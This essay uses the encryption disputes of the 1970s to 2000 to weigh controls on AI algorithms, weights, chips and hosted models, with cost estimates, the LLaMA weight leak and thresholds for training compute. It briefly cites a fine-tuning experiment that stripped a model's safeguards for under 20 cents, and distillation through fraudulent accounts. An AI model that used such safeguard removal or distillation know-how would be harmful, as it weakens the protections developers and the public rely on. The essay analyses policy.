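# What the Crypto Wars Imply for Controlling AI Models, Weights and Algorithms

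## The encryption disputes and the parts of an AI model

The crypto wars were a series of disputes, mainly in the United States from the 1970s to 2000, over government limits on strong encryption. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s, armies, diplomats and intelligence services were almost the only ones who studied or used it. When academics and then software companies began working on it, the US government tried to review their research, license their exports and obtain copies of users' keys, and it investigated a programmer whose code had spread abroad. By 2000, the government had abandoned or loosened nearly all of these controls.

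AI has revived interest in that record. A trained AI model is a file of numbers, and anyone who has the file can copy it, much as anyone could copy an encryption program in 1995. Some people conclude that governments will fail to contain AI models for the same reasons they failed to contain encryption. Others answer that an advanced model depends on scarce chips and expensive training, which encryption never needed, or that its misuse could do far more harm. Judging between these views requires knowing what officials tried to control during the encryption disputes and what an AI model consists of.

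### Algorithms, keys and code

An encryption algorithm is a fixed procedure for turning readable text into ciphertext and back. In classical encryption, the sender and receiver both know the algorithm and share a secret key. The algorithm can be public because secrecy depends on the key, which the National Academies, advisers to the US government on science, defined in 1996 as "a piece of information, not a material object". Public-key cryptography, which academics developed in the 1970s, let strangers communicate securely over the internet without agreeing on a secret in advance.

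A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values. If the algorithm is sound, an eavesdropper can do little better than try them in turn, and each added bit doubles the work. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, estimated that a personal computer of 1992 could break one in a month or so. Sixteen more bits multiply the work by 65,536, so the same machine would have needed more than 5,000 years for a 56-bit key. (Whitfield Diffie had helped to invent public-key cryptography, and both authors worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer maker that stood to gain from freer exports. Theirs is a participants' history, though a detailed one.)

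Officials used key length to tell civilian products from military ones. This never worked well, because a cipher strong enough for a very large bank transfer will also protect a military secret.

Programmers write an algorithm as source code, in a language that people can read. A program called a compiler translates this into object code, the instructions that a processor executes and that people can hardly read. For years most software companies sold object code and kept their source code as a trade secret. The distinction came to matter in law because source code is also text that people can print in a book.

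### Four controls and how each ended

The disputes began with research papers. In 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, warning that presenting certain cryptography papers at its symposium might break the arms export law. Meyer worked for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* explains that, on his reading, publishing a paper was legally no different from exporting nuclear weapons. The institute went ahead, and the government did nothing. The NSA's director later denied any part in the letter. In 1978 the Patent Office imposed secrecy orders on two inventions, a cheap voice scrambler and an encryption device from George Davida, a University of Wisconsin professor. It withdrew both orders within the year after protests.

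A study group seeking a compromise then rejected compulsory review and recommended that the NSA invite authors to submit manuscripts before publication, without requiring them to accept its advice. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, counted about 46 papers reviewed this way; the NSA had found security implications in two of them. According to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996), the scheme was still running in the mid-1990s, the agency had asked for only a few changes, and academic research appeared to have suffered no lasting chilling effect.

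Export law gave officials much more control. Encryption products were on the US Munitions List with weapons, and a company needed an individual licence that named the customer. In 1992 the NSA, the Commerce Department and RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software, agreed on faster approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits. Most stronger products stayed on the list. The controls also affected American users, because the typical computer company made more than half its sales abroad and few companies thought it worth building a strong version for home and a weak one for export. Diffie and Landau, who are critics of the policy, say it succeeded for forty years before the internet overtook it.

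The government's retreat took about three years. On 30 December 1996, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) moved most encryption products from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list of goods with both civilian and military uses. The licensing staff moved with them, and critics expected little to change. In September 1998 officials eased the export of 56-bit products, but by then customers around the world wanted 128 bits. Lawsuits such as *Bernstein v. United States*, over a free-speech right to publish code, added to the pressure, as did Congress. A bill to curb the controls had cleared five House committees by 16 September 1999, when Vice President Al Gore announced that the administration would rewrite the rules itself.

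The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), published on 14 January, let companies export encryption of any strength to private customers almost everywhere, and retail products to foreign governments as well. Exporters still had to submit products for a one-time technical review, and anyone who posted open source code online had to notify the bureau. The European Union freed trade in encryption with its close partners that June. The United States followed with matching terms for the EU and eight other countries in a rule published in the Federal Register (2000) on 19 October. Because the administration relaxed the regulations without a change in the law, it kept its legal power to control exports.

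Key escrow was an attempt to permit strong encryption while keeping a way in for the authorities. A third party would hold a copy of each user's key, which the authorities could obtain. The White House announced the plan on 16 April 1993 as a voluntary programme for telephones, using a device called the Clipper chip, that would still serve "the legitimate needs of law enforcement" (quoted in ACM 1994). The government adopted the standard in February 1994 although nearly all the written comments opposed it, and few customers bought the products. Officials tried again from 1997 with a two-year scheme that made it easier to export 56-bit products if companies promised to develop "key recovery", which was much the same as key escrow. They abandoned that scheme too, before the two years were up. Mandated access did not fail everywhere, since in 1994 Congress required telephone carriers to build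 wiretapping into their networks.

Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), an email encryption program, in June 1991, according to the website phreak-fm (2026). Friends put it on electronic bulletin boards, and within weeks people on several continents were running it. Its keys were far longer than the export rules permitted. A federal grand jury in San Jose investigated its publication for more than a year, and prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without charges or an explanation. Diffie and Landau suspect that the decision had something to do with a book in which MIT Press had printed PGP's entire source code, in a typeface that scanners read easily. The government had not tried to challenge the book.

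Diffie and Landau argue that the controls gave way when they did mainly because the internet created a demand for encryption that nobody could ignore and made information harder to stop at a border. They also point to the armed forces, which wanted to save money by buying ordinary commercial software and so needed that software to be secure. Open-source programming also weakened the controls, because export licensing presumed an identifiable manufacturer with a finished product, and officials had no good way to handle programs that loose groups of volunteers wrote across many countries.

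### The parts of an AI model

A large AI model has more parts than an encryption program, and a government could regulate any of them. The algorithm is the part most like cryptography. In AI, "algorithm" covers both the architecture, which is the pattern in which the model combines numbers, and the training procedure. Researchers have published a great deal of both. Developers also need data, which for a language model means huge amounts of text and computer code, and chips that specialise in doing simple arithmetic in bulk. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the United States and China control about ninety per cent of the computing power behind the most advanced systems.

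The training run brings these together. A language model starts with arbitrary numbers, called weights, and uses them to predict the next word in a passage from the data. Its first guesses are worthless. A formula scores the size of the error, or loss, *L*, and the training software then nudges every weight *w* in the direction that would have made the error smaller:

*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

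Here ∂*L*/∂*w* is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes, and *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step. The software repeats this over the whole body of data, on thousands of chips for weeks or months. The total number of arithmetic operations is the training compute.

Training produces a file of weights, which together with the architecture makes the model work. Kimi K3, a large model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, which would fill 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each, a common format. That is too much to print in a book, as MIT Press did with PGP, but it fits on a single large hard drive.

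Running the finished model on new input is called inference. It does not change the weights and takes a tiny fraction of the computation used in training, although a model of Kimi K3's size still needs a rack of expensive chips to answer at a useful speed. Control depends heavily on who runs the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and modify, and cannot recall the copies. The provider of a hosted model keeps the weights on its servers, and users send it requests over the internet. The provider can log those requests, refuse some of them, or close an account.

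The table matches each control from the encryption disputes with the parts of an AI model that a similar rule would reach.

| Control | What it acted on in encryption | How it ended | What it would act on in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of research | Papers and patent applications on new algorithms | Voluntary review, with few requests for changes | Papers and code on architectures and training methods |
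| Export licensing | Software and devices, sorted largely by key length | Most exports free after a technical review | Weights sent abroad, foreign users' access to hosted models, chips |
| Key escrow | Products, through a stored copy of each user's key | Few buyers; officials dropped the export bargain in 1998 | Safeguards or access features that the law requires in a model or chip |
| Investigation of publishers | A programmer whose source code spread online | No charges | Developers who release open weights, and people who repost them |

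The comparison between encryption and AI is weakest for export licensing, because an encryption licence concerned copies of a product, while an AI licence could concern a copy of the weights, a shipment of hardware, or a connection to a server in another country. The training run has no counterpart in encryption. Someone with an encryption algorithm and an ordinary computer could generate a key in a moment and start encrypting, but an AI algorithm does nothing useful until somebody has paid to train it.

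### Where the comparison came from

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), which grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017, contains an early and influential statement of the parallel. Its 26 authors included Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the civil liberties group that had backed Bernstein's lawsuit, and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and now head of the AI company Anthropic. An appendix on technologies with both peaceful and harmful uses notes that AI, like cryptography, is immaterial, runs on general-purpose hardware, has a very wide range of legitimate uses, and can protect people as well as harm them. The paper infers from these similarities that governments might turn by default to the controls they had once applied to cryptography, and advises them to avoid doing so or to proceed only with great care.

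Brundage and colleagues were warning about what governments might do, and they did not show that such controls must fail. Elsewhere in the same appendix, they weakened one of their own four similarities. They observed that developers increasingly trained and ran AI on specialised chips, which might make it feasible to build restrictions into the hardware, and they asked whether anyone could monitor the world's stock of computing power as inspectors monitor fissile material. They also described what they called central access licensing, in which customers use a capability over the internet without receiving the underlying code. The provider could then limit the speed of use and forbid malicious uses, though they noted that a user might reconstruct a model by querying it often enough. A related practice, training a new model on another's outputs, is now called distillation.

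The comparison returned to the news in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the company could not quickly separate its foreign users from the rest, so it disabled the models for everyone. In *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, Sherman (2026) concluded from history that governments have had much less success in controlling exports of software and data than of physical goods. Encryption supports that generalisation well, but Anthropic's models were hosted, and no ordinary customer had a copy of the weights. Anthropic could therefore withdraw them worldwide at short notice, which Zimmermann could not have done with PGP once it had reached the bulletin boards.

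## Whether trained weights are "math" that cannot be banned

Many people who expect AI controls to fail say that you cannot ban math. In *YOU CANNOT BAN MATH, SOFTWARE, OR PHYSICS*, the blogger guillermopower applied this slogan to the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models and grouped those models with encryption and design files for 3D-printed guns: "Mathematics cannot be restricted. A file on the internet cannot be unshared."

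As an argument about encryption, the slogan has four steps:

1. An encryption method is a piece of mathematics, and a few lines describe it completely.
2. A competent person anywhere can rebuild it from the description, or discover it independently.
3. Copies cost nothing, and nobody can call them back.
4. A ban therefore deprives only the people who obey it.

People who apply this argument to AI add that weights are numbers and running a model is arithmetic, so these can't be banned either. That description is true, but it proves little, because a film on a disc and the key to a bank's records are also numbers. "Math" can mean a general method, which anyone could work out, or one particular enormous number, which perhaps only one company has.

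The steps also conflate the costs of producing an item from scratch, copying it, and running it. For encryption, all three are close to zero, so nobody in the 1990s had much reason to separate them.

### RSA and Kimi K3

RSA, the public-key method that Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman developed in 1977, bears out the first two steps. A user picks two prime numbers, *p* and *q*, and multiplies them to get *n*. The user then picks a number *e* and finds another, *d*, such that *e* × *d* leaves a remainder of 1 on division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1). Anyone who knows *n* and *e* can encrypt a message *m*, written as a number smaller than *n*, but only the holder of *d* can decrypt the result:

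*c* = *m*ᵉ mod *n*  and  *m* = *c*ᵈ mod *n*

Here "mod *n*" means the remainder after division by *n*. With the small primes 61 and 53, *n* is 3,233. If *e* is 17, then *d* is 2,753, and the message 65 is encrypted as 2,790. In the programming language Python, the encryption is a single expression, `pow(m, e, n)`, and a student can write the rest in an afternoon. A secure product also needs random padding and primes hundreds of digits long, but textbooks explain those too. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, had found essentially the same method in 1973, but the agency kept it secret and the three academics later found it independently.

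The design of Kimi K3, Moonshot's open-weight model, spreads in much the same way. vLLM is a popular program for running models, and its team's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) describes how one component spread. Moonshot released the component's code, and an independent programmer named Shikhar Mishra published a version that ran faster on one type of chip. Within a day, the vLLM team had tested his version and begun building it into their program.

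Nobody can do this with the weights, because the model's design does not specify their values and the only known way to find useful ones is training. The training program, the data and the random starting numbers together more or less determine the weights, so a defender of the slogan could answer that the weights do have a short description. But the data are vast, and the description is useless to anyone who cannot afford to carry out the training.

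Rediscovery also means something different for weights than for algorithms. Clifford Cocks and, later, Rivest, Shamir and Adleman independently worked out what became known as RSA encryption, and they needed only paper to do it. Two developers who start training from different random numbers will end up with different weights, even if their models perform equally well. A rival can therefore match what a model does without reproducing its weights, but has to pay for a training run.

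### What producing a model costs

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use a simple formula to turn training compute into dollars:

cost = *C* / (*P* × *u* × 3,600) × *h*

*C* is the number of operations in the run, *P* is one chip's peak number of operations per second, *u* is the fraction of that peak the run achieves, and *h* is the hourly price of a chip. For Nvidia's H800 chip, Denain and Wu take *P* as 9.89 × 10¹⁴, *u* as 0.15 to 0.35 for the main stage of training, and *h* as $1.50 to $3. With these figures, a run of 10²⁶ operations needs roughly 80 million to 190 million chip-hours and costs about $120 million to $560 million. Lower-precision arithmetic would reduce the cost. Reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, would raise it because it uses the chips less efficiently.

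A run of that size is a reasonable measure of the frontier. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, some of them frontier models, had taken less than 10²⁶ operations. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, relayed a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" still allows the largest models to have used more, which is a sensible caution, since governments worry about those models. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, charts estimates from the research group Epoch AI up to July 2026 and arrives at the same range. The most expensive run so far cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023.

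The final training run accounts for the smaller part of the cost of developing a model. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, only a tenth of it on the final runs for released models. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. At two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs took 23 and 12 per cent of the spending. Anthropic reportedly spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Low headline figures usually leave out this research. Reports put the cost of an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, at $4.6 million, but the company's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, said that this was "not an official number" and that research and experiments made up a major part of the cost (Lv, 2025, *Moonshot AI's CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2*).

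A rough estimate for Kimi K3 is possible from its design. Training takes about six operations per active weight for each token, a token being a word or a piece of one:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

*N* is the number of weights the model uses for each token, and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. Moonshot AI's model card for *Kimi K3* gives *N* as 104 billion. If we assume *D* was 30 trillion, the run took about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations. By Denain and Wu's formula, that would cost between $22 million and $105 million, excluding experiments. This is much less than the largest American runs cost, but far more than an individual or a university department could pay.

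### What copying and running cost

Moonshot released Kimi K3 at about four bits per weight, a quarter of the size of the common two-byte format. At exactly four bits, its 2.8 trillion weights would take up 1.4 terabytes. The actual file is slightly larger because it also stores scaling factors and keeps some parts at higher precision. The cloud company Hyperstack downloaded it the day after release and measured 1.56 terabytes (*Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference*, 2026). The size hardly matters over a network. Hyperstack put complete copies on four machines at once in about 32 minutes, and a household connection of 100 megabits per second would need a day and a half to download one.

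Running Kimi K3 takes expensive hardware. The model is a "mixture of experts", which means its designers divided most of the network into 896 blocks, and each token passes through only 16 of them. This reduces the arithmetic but not the memory required, because the next token may need any of the other blocks, so the whole file has to sit in the chips' fast memory. The vLLM team found that it barely fits on a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, and that it needs at least 16 of the previous type, the B200. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends 64 or more chips for efficient service. Hyperstack got it working on 32 older H100 chips, which it priced at $64 an hour, or about $560,000 for a year of continuous use, on spare capacity that the cloud provider can take back. That set-up accepted up to 49 requests at a time, so a group of users could share the expense.

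An hour on the rented chips therefore costs roughly a millionth of what the training run may have cost. Anyone who has the file avoids nearly all the expense of producing the model.

| Item | Producing it independently | Copying it | Running it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | An afternoon's programming | Free | Any computer |
| A published training algorithm | Some weeks of skilled programming | Free | A full training run |
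| Unpublished frontier weights | Up to several hundred million dollars for the final run, plus research | Requires a leak or a theft | A cluster of data-centre chips |
| Kimi K3's published weights | Perhaps $22 million to $105 million, plus research | Half an hour on a fast link | 8 to 32 data-centre chips, or $64 an hour |

The slogan that math cannot be banned fits a training algorithm about as well as it fits RSA. Researchers can rebuild the algorithm from a paper, and a government that tried to recall it would do no better than the investigators who looked into PGP. But using the algorithm requires paying for a training run.

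The argument fits unpublished weights badly, because they are closer to an encryption key than to an encryption algorithm. A 2,048-bit key is a number, yet a bank can keep it secret. The fourth step of the argument also fails here, because a rule that binds only law-abiding companies is enough if those companies are the only ones that hold the weights. The comparison with a key is limited, however, because a bank that loses a key can easily generate another and stop using the old one, whereas a developer whose weights leak cannot disable the stolen copy.

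Published weights fall in between. Nobody can withdraw Kimi K3 now, but most people who want to run it will still have to rent hardware from companies that keep customer records, and a government could regulate those companies. Such rules would hamper a small criminal group more than a foreign state with its own data centres. They would also have gaps, because the model can run on chips that aren't American. The *Kimi K3* setup guide for SGLang, another program that runs models, includes instructions for Huawei's Ascend chips.

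### Hard cases

A small open-weight model comes much closer to RSA. Eight billion weights at four bits each take up four gigabytes, which a good laptop can hold and run. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, notes that free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio already let people run such models at home, where no cloud provider can monitor their use. Small models are also cheaper to produce. Training one of this size on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10²³ operations, or $1 million to $4 million by the same formula. A ban on a small model that is already public would be nearly as hopeless as a ban on PGP, because the training has already been paid for and anyone can download the weights.

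An add-on is smaller still. Someone who wants to adapt a model need not change all its weights. In a common method, low-rank adaptation, the original table of weights *W* stays as it is, and training finds two thin tables, *A* and *B*, whose product corrects it:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has eight columns and *A* has eight rows, together they contain 65,536, or 1/256 as many. An add-on that corrects two tables in each of a model's 32 layers contains 4.2 million numbers, takes up about eight megabytes, and fits in an email. It can also be very cheap to make. Gomes cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues (2024) undid a model's safeguards with ten training examples for less than 20 cents. In size and cost, then, an add-on is as hard to ban as an encryption program. But it does nothing without the model it was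 made for. If that model is public, a rule against the add-on is unlikely to work. If the developer has kept the weights on its own servers, outsiders can't use the add-on, so a rule is hardly needed.

A leak turns unpublished weights into published ones. In February 2023 Meta announced its LLaMA models and gave the weights only to researchers it approved. About a week later someone posted them on a file-sharing network. Meta had some links taken down, but copies kept circulating. The leak removed secrecy, the one barrier that had kept outsiders away, though the models still cost as much to train and run. After that, the law could still be used against people who reposted the weights or sold access to them, but it could no longer eliminate the weights themselves.

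### A control that fails once

Defenders of the slogan have a good answer to all of this. They can grant that weights are expensive to produce and that a company can guard them, and reply that the guard has to succeed every time. A smuggled rifle arms one person, but a leaked file serves everyone who can run it, for as long as anyone keeps a copy. If *n* organisations hold comparable weights, and each has an independent chance *p* per year of losing or releasing them, the chance that none has escaped after *t* years is

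(1 − *p*)ⁿᵗ

If five companies hold the weights and each has a 5 per cent risk of a leak per year, the chance of no leak in three years is 46 per cent. These inputs are invented, but the formula shows that the overall odds can be poor even when each company has good security. The hardware barrier weakens in the meantime. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026) calculates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has been falling about thirteenfold a year.

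The reply is right about any single set of weights. It is a weaker argument against control in general, because each failure of control releases one model but not the next. The LLaMA leak lost most of its importance within five months, when Meta released a better successor for anyone to download. RSA was different, since people used it for decades after its publication in the 1970s. But successors reassure a company more than a security agency, because a model that can help someone build a weapon can still do so after better models appear.

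How much a leak matters also depends on what is already public. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the best open-weight models in the first half of 2026 were about four months behind the best closed ones on a general index of ability. If the same gap held for a dangerous skill, a leak would make that skill public only about four months earlier than if the weights had stayed secret. However, a general index is a poor guide to any one skill, and the gap could be much wider for the most dangerous ones.

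### "Cannot" and "should not"

The slogan that math cannot be banned is about what governments can do, but people often use it to argue about what governments should do. Whether a ban can be enforced doesn't settle whether it is a good idea, since a ban may be worth having even if some people evade it, and governments may be able to enforce one that is a mistake.

Few laws completely prevent what they prohibit. Copyright law has not ended piracy, but it has changed what most people do and what companies dare to sell. In the discussion of printed guns, guillermopower quotes a 2013 US government memo which conceded that a ban "may deter, but cannot completely prevent their production", and takes this as official proof that the control cannot work. But whether partial success is enough depends on the harm. If the danger comes from large numbers of casual users, a rule that stops most of them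 prevents most of the harm, but if one determined group could cause a catastrophe, deterring everybody else achieves little.

On the other side, guillermopower objects that restricting a model which finds software flaws takes it away from the people who repair them. Gomes argues that limits on open weights would push users towards unmonitored tools and leave poorer countries dependent on a few foreign providers, while accepting that open weights make safeguards easy to remove. Both arguments are about consequences and would be just as strong if weights were easy to control, so they do not depend on the slogan that weights are "math" that cannot be banned. The separate claim that a constitution forbids such a ban, because code is speech, does not depend on it either.

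According to guillermopower, an export ban on a model is unworkable because it fails "the moment a foreign lab replicates the capability". That argument has little to do with mathematics. The example is Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, which reported sixteen days after the June order that its newest model came close to one of the restricted models at finding software bugs. This was Zhipu's own comparison on one kind of task. Even taken at face value, it concerns how fast a well-funded rival can catch up, and people could raise the same objection to a ban on exporting jet engines.

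## How long high training costs keep a capability scarce

A rival without a leading model's weights can train its own model, and the cost of matching any given model falls every year as developers find training methods that need less computation. Competitors can also train on a better model's outputs, or someone can steal the weights and skip the training. These routes differ in speed and in what a company or government can do about them.

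### Better algorithms

A developer with a better training method can reach the same capability with less computation, or use the same amount to train a more capable model. Researchers express this as "effective compute", which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines as the efficiency gain multiplied by the training compute. With a method twice as efficient, 10²⁵ operations achieve what previously took 2 × 10²⁵.

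The best current estimate of the yearly gain comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), who in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used 1,324 test scores to place 179 models on one scale of ability. They assumed that a model's ability *A* depends on its training compute *C* in this way:

*A* = *k* ln *C* + *b*

Here *k* is the benefit of extra computation and *b* is the quality of the training methods. The estimate of *k* comes from comparing large and small models within each of three generations of Meta's LLaMA family, because models in the same generation share training methods. It averaged 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a fixed level of ability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

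Estimates of the yearly gain range from none to fiftyfold, with one LLaMA generation implying fourfold and another twentyfold. When Ho and colleagues tracked the models with the best methods instead of those with the highest scores, they got ninefold. Earlier work had settled on threefold, the figure in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). The formula also assumes that a new method helps small and large runs equally. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* describes experiments on methods from 2012 to 2023 in which the gains grew with the size of the run, so a small developer may benefit less than these averages suggest.

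As an illustration, suppose a capability takes 10²⁶ operations and $100 million today. If the requirement falls by a factor *g* each year, then after *t* years it is

*C*(*t*) = 10²⁶ / *g*ᵗ

At sixfold a year, the same capability takes a thirty-sixth as much after two years: about 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations and $2.8 million.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Operations after one year | Operations after two years | Cost after two years | Time until 10²⁵ operations suffice |
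|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | $11 million | 25 months |
| 6× | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | $2.8 million | 15 months |
| 9× | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | $1.2 million | 13 months |

Chips also improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computation each year, which would reduce the $2.8 million to $1.6 million. But across the full range that Ho and colleagues give, the cost after two years could be anywhere from $40,000 to the original $100 million.

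These sums cover only the final run, for a developer who already knows the methods. The same is true of the best-known low figure. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, and reported that training it took 2.788 million chip-hours, or $5.576 million at $2 an hour. DeepSeek said this excluded its earlier research and trial runs, and the research firm SemiAnalysis put the company's total investment in infrastructure at roughly $1.3 billion. But someone repeating the run a year later would have avoided much of the research expense, because DeepSeek had published its methods.

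Progress may have sped up since Ho and colleagues collected their data. In a December 2026 post, Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in ability to algorithms, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. Two weeks earlier, Pachocki (2026) had published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the main stage of training and before reinforcement learning. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast.

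That sevenfold figure cannot directly replace the sixfold one, because it measures a change of pace, and loss also falls when a developer uses more computation. The commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that the pace changed because OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and then applied two years of research and a stock of unused computing power at once. thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that OpenAI tested its models on only a small amount of text, though he doubts that this explains the curve. Progress on general indices of ability has not sped up as much.

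### What this does to a compute threshold

Several laws use a fixed amount of training compute, most often 10²⁶ operations, to decide which models they cover. In the illustration, a law with that threshold would cover the first developer, who used 10²⁶ operations, but miss one who achieved the same capability a year later with 1.7 × 10²⁵. A threshold of 10²⁵ would cover developers who achieved it within about 15 months of the first.

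Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ operations to train shows that this has already happened at the frontier. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan suggested a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that figure in a single run, even without slowing its own research. His colleague Sam McCandlish said a threshold of 10²⁶ alone could miss some capable models. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers since June. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes it trains more efficiently.

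David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a threshold of 10²⁵ operations would burden smaller developers and favour rich ones. He puts the leading models near 10²⁷ operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Anthropic's disclosure four days later makes that figure look too high for most Claude models, although the largest may have used far more than the rest. His concern about small developers still holds. With a sixfold yearly efficiency gain, a legislature would have to divide its threshold by six every year to keep covering the same capability, and within two years a rule written for $100 million projects would apply to $2.8 million ones.

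If governments agreed to limit AI development, their inspectors would also have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips to detect the same capability as algorithms improved. backslashN raised this problem for Plan A, a proposal to publish algorithmic advances while inspectors watch every computing cluster large enough to exploit them. Publishing the advances would make smaller clusters dangerous sooner, because less computation would suffice. Vladimir Nesov replied that much depends on how much computation the dangerous abilities need, and guessed that a model on the level of Claude Fable 5 would still take about 10²⁶ operations with the newest methods.

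*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo 2025) identified another weakness of thresholds before these figures appeared. Legislators had assumed that ability comes mainly from larger pretraining runs, but the new "reasoning" models gained much of theirs in other ways. A limit on pretraining loss, which Pachocki suggests as a shared standard, would not solve this. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3, 0.876 against 0.902, but also scored lower on Anthropic's index of ability, 137 against 149. A limit set between the two losses would have covered GPT-4.5 but not the more capable o3.

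### Why the frontier can stay scarce

Falling costs help the leader too. Suppose that two developers use the same methods and the leader has more computing power. In the formula from Ho and colleagues, *b* is then the same for both, and the gap in ability is

*A*(leader) − *A*(follower) = *k* ln(*C*(leader) / *C*(follower))

A leader with ten times the follower's computation scores 0.39 units higher. The frontier had been rising by about 0.55 units a year, so that is a lead of roughly eight months. A new method that both developers adopt raises both scores and leaves the gap unchanged. The follower can match last year's best model for a fraction of last year's price, but by then the leader has a better one.

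The leaders are also buying more computation. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and that OpenAI's spending is tripling each year. Most of Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 went on research and development (Downing 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). A follower has to expand at a similar rate just to avoid falling further behind.

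Companies also guard their best methods. When METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's reason, which was to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers". A follower that cannot read about such a method has to rediscover it, and until then its costs may fall more slowly than the leader's. This secrecy is fragile because an employee who changes jobs can remember a good idea, though not a trillion weights.

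Lasting scarcity at the frontier protects against some dangers more than others. In a July 2026 statement on open-weight models, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said his main worry was that an authoritarian government might build more powerful models than the United States and gain permanent military superiority. That danger depends on relative capability, so a lasting lead gives some protection. He also feared that criminals or terrorists would use models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. For that danger, the falling price matters more than the lead, because a model remains just as dangerous after better ones appear.

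### Distillation

Distillation lets a follower benefit from the leader's work without seeing the weights or the methods. The follower sends many prompts to the leader's stronger model, stores the answers, and trains its own model to predict them word by word. The resulting model has different weights but gives similar answers on the kinds of task the prompts covered.

Training a model on another model's answers is cheap because the copier avoids most of the search for good answers. In reinforcement learning, a model may fail at a hard problem many times before it produces a solution worth learning from, and the developer pays for every attempt. A copier gets a worked solution for the price of one request. The copier still needs a competent model to start from, but can download one.

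Anthropic has given the clearest public account of the scale of distillation. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Assuming, for illustration, that each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion tokens. Training a model with 104 billion active weights, the same number as Kimi K3, for one pass over these tokens would take about 2 × 10²² operations, a thousandth of the estimated total for Kimi K3's own training run.

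Amodei said in his July statement that distillation cannot make Chinese models equal to American ones but can bring them "to within a few months of the US frontier". Anthropic has a stake in this claim, since it sells the models that others copy and wants the government to act against the copying. The estimate is still plausible, because outsiders also measure a gap of a few months between open-weight and closed models. That gap does not show how much of the catching up comes from distillation rather than the followers' own research, which is considerable at Moonshot and DeepSeek. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their calculation, so costs may fall by more than sixfold a year for a follower that can query a better model.

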